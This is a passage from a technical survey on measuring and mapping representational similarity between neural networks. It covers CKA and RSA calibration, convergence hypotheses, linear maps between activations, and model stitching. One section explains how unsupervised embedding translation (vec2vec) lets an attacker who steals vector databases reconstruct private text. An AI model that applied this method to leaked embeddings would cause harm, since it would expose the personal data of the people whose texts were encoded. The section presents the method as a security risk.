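Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured how much this matters in practice by comparing the vision model DINOv2 with 12 language models, using ImageNet photographs and detailed captions. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. When they kept only those three, RSA between the vision and language models was 0.75. As they added the rest, it fell to 0.55. Each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising, so the added directions were not simply noise.

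The same data look much more or less aligned depending on the metric. Vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as two vision models did when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% as much when measured with RSA. The CKA figure alone would suggest that a vision model and a language model are nearly as similar as two vision models.

Scores that ignore rotation also don't measure how a task is divided among individual units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, some with an extra loss that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% with or without the extra loss. Compared with ordinary networks, the specialised ones scored 0.976 on CKA and 0.961 on RSA, while pairs of ordinary networks scored 0.976 and 0.958. A measure of how the units are organised fell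 from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks were also somewhat less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%). Finding out whether two models use the same units or circuits therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

### Bigger networks and the best of many layer pairs

Both of these effects make it risky to compare scores across model sizes. Bigger models are usually wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. They are also deeper, which inflates the best score over all layer pairs, the figure that many studies report. With $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, the expected maximum under chance can exceed the average by an amount of order

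$$\sigma\sqrt{\log(L_AL_B)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the chance fluctuations. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers were independent random noise. The best CKA was clearly higher with 128 layers per model than with two, though nothing was related to anything. A plot of raw best-layer CKA against model size can therefore slope upwards even if no real similarity is growing.

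### Calibrating a score against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any score and any way of summarising layers:

1. Fix the metric, the preprocessing and the summary (such as the maximum over layer pairs), and choose a significance level $\alpha$, usually 0.05.
2. Compute the summary on the real pairing. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Shuffle the inputs of model B, using the same shuffle in every layer, and repeat the entire computation, including the search for the best pair. Do this $K$ times.
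4. Sort the $K$ shuffled values together with $T_{\text{obs}}$, and take the value at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right).$$

6. Report the p-value as well: one plus the number of shuffled values at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$, divided by $K+1$.

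A raw score of 0.60 gives a calibrated score of 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and 0.50 if the threshold is 0.20. In the four-input example, so many shuffles reach the raw score of 0.78 that the threshold is also 0.78, and the calibrated score is 0.

Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlations between layers, which affect how high the maximum can go by chance. In the simulations, calibrating the maximum itself stopped it from rising with depth, while calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If many of them are tokens from the same text, one should shuffle whole texts, because treating the tokens as independent makes the threshold too low.

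### Are models converging?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways. In their best-known test, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and computed mKNN with $k=10$. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The overlap is well above chance but small. In Koepke and colleagues' rerun, DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA scored 0.135, so on average they shared between one and two of each input's ten neighbours.

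Gröger and colleagues repeated this test with 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibrating the best-layer score. They then correlated each score with the ranking of the language models by capability:

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that the apparent global convergence was largely a product of the models' width and depth, and that the models' activations still match in which inputs are near each other, but not in how near they are. A version of CKA that emphasises close pairs showed no alignment after calibration. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

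In October 2026, Shi and colleagues challenged the first half of that conclusion. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's participation ratio, so the threshold for a maximum over layers tends to follow the layers with the highest ratio. In a family of models, that threshold can grow faster than the score. Calibration then reverses the trend even though the representations haven't changed. For the LLaMA-1 family, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues predicted the drop from properties of the individual models. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend with language-model size kept its original sign. The trend for mKNN doesn't have this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

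This objection seems right. It shows that the disappearance of the CKA trend is weak evidence against global convergence, but it provides little evidence for convergence. Debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance would be a better test, because its chance level is zero for every layer.

Another objection is that CKA and mKNN differ in more than whether they are "global" or "local". CKA also uses the sizes of similarities, whereas mKNN uses only which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences with a global counterpart to mKNN. This measure uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models share. Over the same number of vision–language pairs, 204, calibrated tree overlap and calibrated mKNN rose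 together, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

They then required shared links to have similar lengths as well. Each shared link counts for $\exp(-|\log(\text{ratio of lengths})|/t)$, where a smaller $t$ is stricter. The scores kept the following shares of their original values:

| Strictness | Shared neighbours (local) | Shared tree links (global) |
|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $t=0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
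| $t=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is inevitable, because at $t=0.01$ a link whose length differs by 10% counts for less than a thousandth as much as one whose length matches. The increase with model size also flattened at both scales as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

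The evidence for the global part is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap mostly repeats mKNN with $k=1$. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with size.

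Different loss functions could plausibly explain why two models agree on neighbours but not on distances. Shi and colleagues analyse a simple setting in which two models learn the same underlying similarities with different loss functions. Both use contrastive training, which pulls related inputs together and pushes others apart. With enough data, one model's squared distances approach $D$ and the other's approach $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is here a temperature setting in the training. The second expression always increases with the first, so the two models agree on every neighbour, yet their CKA stays below 1. Real networks need not behave like this, as several predictions from Shi and colleagues' two theoretical models failed on trained networks that didn't meet the assumptions.

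#### How fine is the agreement?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which is a fairly broad neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues kept the same queries but added up to 15 million other image–caption pairs as possible neighbours. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, mKNN with $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable when $k$ grew with the set to remain 1% of it. They take this to mean that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. For example, the images nearest to a photograph of a car might show other cars in the same pose, while the captions nearest to its caption might describe cars of the same make.

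Shi and colleagues point out that keeping $k$ fixed in a larger set compares models over shorter distances, so at least part of the fall comes from a stricter test. But two models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on that test, so the fall also reflects a real disagreement between vision and language models at short range. It doesn't refute the finding that stronger language models agree better with vision models at the coarser scale, where the trend persists even with a million pairs.

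Koepke and colleagues found that vision–language RSA reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models within single ImageNet classes, compared with 51–58% over the whole set. One would expect the reverse if vision and language models disagreed mainly about fine distinctions.

Language models also agree with each other less on the distances between nearby inputs than on distances overall. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models using a version of RSA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in at least one of the two models. On ordinary web text, the score was about 0.10 for the nearest 0.5% of inputs, 0.31 for the nearest 20% and 0.53 for all pairs. Small errors can reorder nearly equal distances, which may explain part of the gap. Restricting the inputs by meaning rather than by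 distance had much less effect, with RSA at 0.50 among paraphrases of a sentence and 0.48 among unrelated sentences.

This is compatible with the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Wu and Khosla measure the level of agreement, while Gröger and colleagues measure how it changes with capability. Local agreement can be lower than global agreement and still grow faster.

#### Does the trend continue?

Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction on newer models, in a set of 55 language models, and found that the result depended on how they measured capability. When they used reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the original ones, and agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their mean would have. When they used HellaSwag (a test of commonsense sentence completion) or prediction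 of Wikipedia text, the trend partly continued, with $R^2$ values of 0.30 and 0.49. The only vision models in these comparisons were DINOv2 models, which may themselves limit the agreement.

Captions may limit it too. One caption describes only part of a scene, so its activation contains a component from the scene and another from the choice of words. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates them by using several captions per scene. If $B$ is the covariance of the scene component, $W$ that of the wording, and one averages $r$ captions, then

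$$\text{observed CKA}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\text{image}}\times A_{\text{text}}(r),\qquad A_{\text{text}}(r)=\frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B+W/r\|_F}.$$

$\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the score one would get with unlimited captions. If wording and scene had equal covariance, the score would be half of $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ with one caption and 80% of it with an average of four. Kutlu tested the formula on 5,000 video clips. Estimates from two captions predicted the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions with a mean error of at most 0.004.

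The correction can change which model scores highest. With single captions, a 22-million-parameter text encoder scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. After correction, it fell behind the Pythia language models on the video data. Within the Pythia family, raw CKA declined with size, largely because the bigger models were more sensitive to wording. The trend in the corrected scores differed between the video clips and a set of photographs, so the correction does not settle whether larger models converge. Better captions alone probably won't close the gap, because Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions raised agreement only up to a length of 100–250 words.

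Networks that perform better do not necessarily have more similar representations. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For two-layer linear networks, they derived the correlation between the learned representations. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the correlation is 0.91 with 11 training examples per input dimension, 0.5 with two, and 0.09 with 1.1. It rises again below one example per dimension, reaching 0.17 with 0.5 examples. Agreement is lowest near the point where the network can just fit its training data exactly. Nonlinear networks and real datasets showed the same pattern, and the networks that generalised better did not always agree more. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models.

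The best-supported claim is therefore that vision and language models agree on coarse neighbourhoods well above chance, and that among the models Huh and colleagues studied, this agreement rises with language ability. Whether global geometry converges is still open. Yao and colleagues note that models with different widths, tokenizers and objectives generally can't satisfy a strict reading of convergence, in which all distances must match.

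### Reporting a score

A reader can interpret a similarity score if its authors report four things:

1. **Metric.** Give the exact variant, including the distance, any normalisation, the value of $k$ for mKNN, and whether CKA is debiased. Add a second score of a different type. Debiased CKA and mKNN make a good pair, because one depends on the large directions and the other on neighbours.
2. **Null baseline.** Give the average score over shuffled pairings, the calibration threshold and the number of shuffles. Shuffling shows only what models with nothing in common would score. Separately trained language models can score much higher, as in the copying tests by Tang and colleagues, so include an unrelated model and a close relative for comparison.
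3. **Number of inputs.** Give it together with the widths of both layers, and repeat the score on half the inputs. If it changes much, the sample is too small or, for mKNN, the scale has shifted. For mKNN, also report a version with $k$ at a fixed share of the inputs.
4. **Layer selection.** Choose the layers before seeing the scores, if possible. Otherwise say how many pairs the search covered, calibrate the maximum as a whole, and show the score at a fixed depth next to it.

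## Fitting a map from one model's activations to another's

Moving a probe or a steering vector between models with different coordinates requires a map that takes an activation from the source model A and predicts the target model B's activation on the same input.

As before, $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' centred activations on $n$ inputs. Call the subtracted means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. A linear map is a matrix $W$ with $d_A$ rows and $d_B$ columns, and its prediction for a new activation $x$ is

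$$\hat y=(x-\mu_A)W+\mu_B .$$

The usual measure of fit is the share of B's variance that the map explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\|Y-XW\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}.$$

A perfect map scores 1, and always predicting B's mean scores 0. A map that does worse than the mean has a negative score.

### Ways to fit a map

Least squares chooses the $W$ that minimises $\|XW-Y\|_F^2$. The solution is

$$W=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}Y .$$

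A linear map $W$ from model A's activations to model B's can rotate, stretch, shear or discard directions. Each column of $W$ is a separate regression that predicts one unit of B from all the units of A, so fitting it requires more pairs of activations than A has units, and preferably many more. If A's activations are Gaussian and B's are a linear function of them plus noise, the expected squared error on held-out pairs is about $1+d_A/(n-d_A-1)$ times the noise variance, where $d_A$ is the number of units in A and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 1,000 units in A, the error is about twice the noise variance for 2,000 pairs and 10% above it for 11,000. Pairs taken from tokens in the same text provide less information than the same number of independent pairs.

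Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$ on large weights, which changes the solution to

$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y .$$

The ridge penalty shrinks the map along directions in which A varies little, where least squares mostly fits noise, and hardly changes it along directions in which A varies a lot. Ridge therefore works even with fewer pairs than units. One chooses $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out pairs.

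Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection $Q$. Since $\|XQ\|_F$ is then fixed, minimising the error amounts to maximising the overlap between $XQ$ and $Y$. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition $X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$:

$$Q=UV^{\top},\qquad s=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\|X\|_F^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and $s$ is the best scale factor, if one wants to include it. The map cannot stretch one direction more than another, so it cannot blow up small, noisy directions. It usually needs less data than least squares for this reason, although a rotation still has about half as many free parameters as a general square matrix.

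A whiten-rotate-recolour map lies between the two. It rescales A's activations to have equal variance in every direction, rotates them, and then gives them B's covariance:

$$W=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,R\,\Sigma_{YY}^{1/2}.$$

Here $R$ is the Procrustes rotation between the two whitened sets. The stretching comes from each model's own covariance, and only the rotation depends on the pairing. Small samples give poor estimates of the covariances, so one usually blends each with a multiple of the identity. Murphy and Brostow (2026) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that whitening closed most of the gap between a plain rotation and ridge regression when they transferred steering vectors between language models.

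Canonical correlations, from the previous section, show how this map relates to least squares. If $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho)\,S^{\top}$, the least-squares map is

$$W=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,P\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho)\,S^{\top}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{1/2},$$

and the whiten-rotate-recolour map is the same expression with every $\rho_i$ set to 1. Where the models correlate at only 0.3, least squares makes a cautious prediction close to the mean, while the whitened rotation predicts a value of full size. Least squares therefore has the lower error on the fitting data, but its predictions vary less than B's real activations do.

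A small neural network can also learn a nonlinear map. If A represents a quantity along a straight line and B represents it along a curve, no linear map will fit well, but a network with one hidden layer may. Fitting the network has no closed-form solution and requires more data than fitting a linear map, as well as a validation set to decide when to stop training. The benefit can be small, as the probe transfers with the purely linear version of MATCHA showed.

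### The four inputs again

In the four-input example, where model B stretches model A's first axis threefold, $X^{\top}X=\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$ and $X^{\top}Y=\mathrm{diag}(6,2)$. The last column shows the result of fitting the same kind of map from B to A.

| Map | Matrix from A to B | $R^2$, A to B | $R^2$, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | diag(1, 1) | 60% | −100% |
| Rotation with one scale factor | diag(2, 2) | 80% | 80% |
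| Ridge, $\lambda=2$ | diag(1.5, 0.5) | 75% | 87% |
| Whiten-rotate-recolour | diag(3, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Least squares | diag(3, 1) | 100% | 100% |

The best rotation from A to B here is the identity. It leaves each of the two inputs on the first axis at distance 2 from its target, for a squared error of 8 out of B's total of 20. Mapping B to A also gives an error of 8, but A's total is only 4, so the map does worse than predicting the mean. Adding a scale factor of 2 to the map from A to B reduces its error to 4 out of 20.

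Ridge with $\lambda=2$ halves both coordinates when mapping from A to B, because A varies equally along its two axes. When mapping from B to A, it shrinks the first coordinate by 10% and the second by 50%, because B varies less along the second. As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge map becomes proportional to $X^{\top}Y$. Murphy and Brostow describe this as approaching the Procrustes rotation, which is true only if all the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ are equal. In this example, the ridge map stretches the first axis three times as much as the second, however large $\lambda$ is.

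### The way back, and narrow source models

Mapping activations from A to B by least squares, then back with a separately fitted least-squares map, multiplies the component along each canonical direction by $\rho_i^2$, the square of its canonical correlation, so the second map doesn't undo the first. A component with a correlation of 0.9 comes back at 81% of its size, and one with a correlation of 0.5 comes back at 25%. This is regression to the mean, because each map pulls its uncertain predictions towards the average. Inverting the first map gives an exact round trip, but it magnifies errors in the weakly correlated directions.

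Procrustes maps between models of equal width undo each other, because the best rotation from B to A is $Q^{\top}$. They no longer do so when a scale factor is fitted separately in each direction. In the example, the factors are 2 and 0.4, so an activation mapped to the other model and back returns at 80% of its original size. One can also train the two maps jointly, as Chen and colleagues do to move SAEs between models.

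Width also limits the map, because the rank of $W$ is at most the smaller of the two widths. If A has 768 units and B has 1,024, all the mapped activations lie in a subspace of B with at most 768 dimensions. The map cannot produce features that B represents along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 256. A nonlinear map's outputs need not lie in a flat subspace, but they still have at most 768 degrees of freedom. A linear map from B to A must discard at least 256 of B's directions.

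With $n$ pairs, a Procrustes or ridge map also has rank at most $n-1$ after centring. Murphy and Brostow fitted maps between language models and image classifiers on fewer than 600 class names, so those maps had rank below 600, however wide the models were.

### Which map should we expect?

Theory gives a partial answer for the last layer. Many models, including GPT-style language models, compute the probability of an output $y$ by taking the dot product of an activation $f(x)$ and a vector $g(y)$ for that output, then applying a softmax. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models assign the same probability to every output for every input, an invertible linear map relates their activations.

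The proof is short. The softmax's normalising constant cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If a second model $(f',g')$ has the same probabilities, it has the same ratios. Take $d$ different outputs $y$, where $d$ is the width, and put the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$ and those of the second model into $L'$. Then $f(x)L=f'(x)L'$ for every input, and if both matrices are invertible,

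$$f'(x)=f(x)\,L\,L'^{-1}.$$

Invertibility requires at least $d+1$ possible outputs. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 to 1,600, but an image classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 units in its last layer has too few.

The theorem covers only the activations that feed the output, not the middle layers from which people usually transfer features. It also assumes equal widths and a shared set of outputs. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true factors behind the data.

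The assumption of identical predictions matters most, because real models never satisfy it. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee a linear map between two models' activations. In their example, one model's activations form a cluster for each output, near that output's vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, with the output vectors rearranged to match. As the output vectors grow longer, both models' probabilities for the same outputs approach 1, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions goes to zero. The activations stay the same throughout, and no linear map relates them.

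The KL divergence misses the difference because it gives almost no weight to unlikely outputs, while the proof depends on the ratios between the probabilities of all outputs. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where some performed equally well but had substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance, based on how log-probability ratios vary, and prove that when it is small, the two models' representations are nearly linearly related. Language models are rarely certain of the next token, so their predictions probably constrain their activations more than a confident classifier's predictions constrain its activations. Roeder and colleagues found that trained models came closer to a linear relation with more data, larger networks and longer training.

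Normalisation layers also require the map to preserve angles. Murphy and Brostow prove that with RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, the rotations, reflections and uniform scaling described earlier are the only linear changes that the next layer can undo. Suppose we replace $h$ with $hM$ and compensate in the next layer with a matrix $T$. Because normalisation changes only the length of a vector, $hM$ and $hT$ must point the same way for every $h$. So $TM^{-1}$ leaves every direction unchanged and must be a uniform scaling. The lengths then match only if $M$ changes the length of every vector by the same factor, so $M$ is a rotation or reflection times a constant. LayerNorm also permits a shift along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, because this shift doesn't affect later layers.

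This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't make two models' angles agree. Two sets of centred activations differ only by a rotation and a scale factor exactly when their inner products are proportional, which is when linear CKA equals 1. Whether a rotation is enough therefore depends on whether the models' global geometry converges, which is an empirical question. Normalisation doesn't seem to determine the answer, because the rotation did no worse relative to ridge regression when Murphy and Brostow replaced LayerNorm with another function in a small image classifier. They suggest that models trained on the same world learn the same relations between concepts, but they don't test this.

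### Are individual axes shared?

If the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary, one model's units would match another's no better than random directions do. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this on 12 language models from six families. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models. For each unit in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most correlated unit in the other, then measured the correlation between the two units on the remaining sentences.

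The average was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when a random rotation was applied to one of the models. The difference is small but appeared in all 12 pairs. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds matched at 0.30. The best rotation found produced much better matches than the original axes did, so the models share their axes only slightly.

Most of the effect seems to come from training. In Pythia models of five sizes, the advantage of the original axes over random ones averaged 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training. The Adam optimizer is one possible cause, as with the outlier coordinates. A map that only paired up single units would lose most of what a rotation can carry over.

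### Relative representations

With ten models, there are 90 ordered pairs and so 90 maps to fit. Relative representations avoid this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs. For anchors $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and a model with activations $E$, the new description of an input $z$ is

$$r(z)=\big[\cos(E(z),E(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(E(z),E(a_k))\big].$$

Every model then produces $k$ numbers with the same meaning, whatever its width, and needs only its own activations for the anchors. The idea relies on the observation that angles between inputs tend to survive retraining while absolute positions do not. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) develops this observation at length. A classifier or decoder trained on one model's relative representations can work on another's without retraining. Maiorca and colleagues have applied this to image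 and text models, reinforcement learning and brain scans of different people.

Rotation and uniform scaling leave cosines unchanged, but stretching does not. With the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the four-input example, a new input at (1, 1) in model A has the relative representation (0.71, 0.71). In model B the same input lies at (3, 1), and its relative representation is (0.95, 0.32). A least-squares map would have accounted for the stretch exactly. The method also needs the same anchors in every model, so it reduces the need for paired data without removing it. Using fewer anchors than units discards some directions. A model's later layers can't use a relative representation directly, so steering requires an extra step to convert it back into the target's coordinates.

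### Alignment without paired data

Producing pairs requires running both models on the same inputs, which is impossible for someone who has only stored vectors from one of them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this case for text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a whole text for search. It introduced vec2vec, which translates embeddings from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one. The method needs no pairs because it can learn from different texts for each encoder.

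Vec2vec passes each embedding through a small network into a shared space and through another into the target space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that they misclassify as real. An embedding could still be matched to the wrong text, so training also requires that translating an embedding there and back recovers the original, and that translation preserves the similarities between pairs of texts. When Jha and colleagues removed either requirement, the share of correct matches for one pair of encoders fell from 91% to zero.

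Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the networks with a nearly orthogonal matrix:

1. Centre the embeddings and scale them to unit length.
2. Group each side into 20 clusters, and match the clusters whose similarities to one another follow the same pattern.
3. Use the matched cluster centres as anchors for relative representations. Repeat the clustering 30 times and combine the results, because a single run is unreliable.
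4. Pair each source embedding with the average of its 50 nearest target embeddings in this relative space, and fit a Procrustes rotation.
5. Apply the rotation, find new neighbours, refit and average with the previous matrix, 50 to 100 times. Then make one final correction using 500 clusters.

Both methods were tested on all 20 ordered pairs of five text encoders. Three of the encoders build on the pretrained model BERT. Top-1 accuracy (called Recall@1 in the MATCHA tests) is how often the right text ranks first among 8,192 candidates.

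| | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, both built on BERT (6 pairs) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-1, different base models (14 pairs) | 0.00 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Training texts, both sides together | – | 2 million | about 52,000 |
| Computing time | – | 1–7 days on a GPU | under 10 minutes on a CPU |

The BERT pairs are easy because their embeddings match without any translation. For the other pairs, mini-vec2vec's success shows that a map close to a rotation is enough to identify the right text.

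Both methods have limits. Vec2vec's training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. For one pair of encoders, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder but only 1% with 10,000. On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training texts, accuracy between encoders with different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, failed completely in some cases and reached at most 72% accuracy. Mini-vec2vec sometimes settled on a worse solution for one pair of encoders, with about 90% accuracy. Dar drew the texts for both encoders from the same dataset, which an attacker may not be able to do.

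These methods make leaked embeddings more dangerous. An attacker who steals a database of vectors can translate them into the space of a public encoder and then use existing tools to reconstruct the text. Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from Enron. For some pairs of encoders, GPT-4o classified up to 80% of the reconstructions as revealing information about the original emails, including names, dates and financial details. The reconstructions were rough, and 50 emails is a small sample. In a test on medical records, the ten disease descriptions closest to a translated embedding included a correct one in 9–36% of cases when the two encoders had different base models. For embeddings from a known encoder, the figure was 76–100%. Keeping the encoder secret is therefore weak protection, and stored embeddings need as much protection as the texts themselves.

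### Checking a map

The first check on a fitted map is how much variance it explains on held-out pairs. Murphy and Brostow, who matched models word by word, did not let words with the same stem appear in both the training and held-out sets, so that fitting the map on "dog" could not raise its score on "dogs".

A map can also be tested on whether it retrieves the right partner, and it can pass this test while explaining little variance. With mini-vec2vec, the average cosine similarity between translated and real embeddings was between 0.49 and 0.71. For vectors of unit length, the variance explained with the best single scale factor is the square of this average, or 24–50%. Yet the method found the right text at least 96% of the time, because the right embedding only had to be closer to the translated one than the 8,191 others were. Such a map can identify a text, but its output may be too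 inaccurate to feed into another model's later layers.

Cosine similarity on uncentred vectors is a poor substitute for either test. In one comparison by Jha and colleagues, a baseline reached an average cosine of 0.85, close to vec2vec's 0.87, but never found the right text, while vec2vec found it 95% of the time. The vectors' shared mean inflates the cosine, and Dar notes that this mean accounts for roughly 30–70% of an embedding's length.

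Refitting the map on shuffled pairs gives the null baseline, which is especially important for scores computed on the fitting data. Murphy and Brostow's Procrustes similarity, which is 1 for a perfect rotation, averaged 0.77 between language models and 0.40 after shuffling. Squaring these gives the variance explained by a scaled rotation, which is 59% for the real pairs and 16% for the shuffled ones. On held-out items, a map fitted to shuffled pairs should explain no variance and retrieve the right partner about once in $n$ tries.

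The last check is to test the map on text unlike the text it was fitted on, and score it by retrieval or centred variance. When Jha and colleagues tested one vec2vec translator on medical records instead of Wikipedia text, its average cosine similarity fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, but its top-1 accuracy fell from 84% to 1%.

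## Model stitching: running one network's early layers into another's late layers

Model stitching runs the target model's later layers on the mapped activations, which directly tests whether the fitted map is accurate enough for the target to run on. A map can fail this test even if it retrieves the right text almost every time.

### The procedure

Start with a source model A and a target model B, both already trained.

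1. Cut A after layer $i$ and keep the early part, $A_{\le i}$. Cut B after layer $j$ and keep the late part, $B_{>j}$.
2. Freeze all the weights in both parts.
3. Insert a small trainable layer $S$, the stitch, between them. The combined network computes $B_{>j}(S(A_{\le i}(x)))$.
4. Train only $S$.
5. Test on held-out inputs, and subtract B's own error from the combined network's error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

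If B misclassifies 5% of images and the stitched network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. The stitch is usually an affine map, with the same map applied to every token in a transformer or at every image position in a convolutional network.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method to test whether two separately trained image networks really differ or only appear to. They found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places could replace those of AlexNet, an object classifier.

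Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a general way to compare networks. The penalty for stitching together networks that differed only in their random starting weights was at most 3 points. When one network was trained with labels and the other without, the penalty was at most 5 points, although CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, also matched convolutional networks with different starting weights using a single affine layer.

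Theorems link stitching error to similarity scores under certain assumptions, but Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching measures something more useful than CKA. If you append 1,000 random coordinates to a layer, CKA falls, while a stitching layer can ignore them. Stitching can also give different results depending on which network supplies the early layers. When a network had seen more data, trained for longer or was wider, stitching its early layers into a weaker network improved the weaker one. Bansal and colleagues concluded that good networks learn much the same representations, and that better networks learn better versions of them.

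### Four ways to train the stitch

Researchers have trained stitches towards four kinds of target:

| Objective | What the stitched network learns to reproduce | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | B's activations at the stitch, $B_{\le j}(x)$ | No |
| Later-layer matching | B's activations at one or more layers after the stitch | No |
| Output matching | B's output probabilities | No |
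| Task training | The correct labels | Yes |

Direct matching is the regression described in the previous section, so least squares solves it in one step. It weights all errors equally, although B's later layers may discard some errors and amplify others. Output matching and task training instead measure only the final result, so the stitch can produce activations that B never produces.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) showed that task-trained stitches do this. They trained ten small residual networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then stitched layers within and between networks. For each layer, they also trained a detector to tell its normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detector separated the task-trained stitch's output from B's real activations almost perfectly. It did so even for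 some stitches that connected a layer to itself and were initialized as the identity.

Task training also failed a basic test of whether a layer is more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. By stitched accuracy, this was true for only 64% of layers in the residual networks and 24% in the transformers, while with direct matching it was true for all of them. Between residual networks, the corresponding layer was the best match 35% of the time with task training and 66% with direct matching. Between transformers, it was the best match 10% of the time with task training and 12% with direct matching, both close to the 8% expected from guessing.

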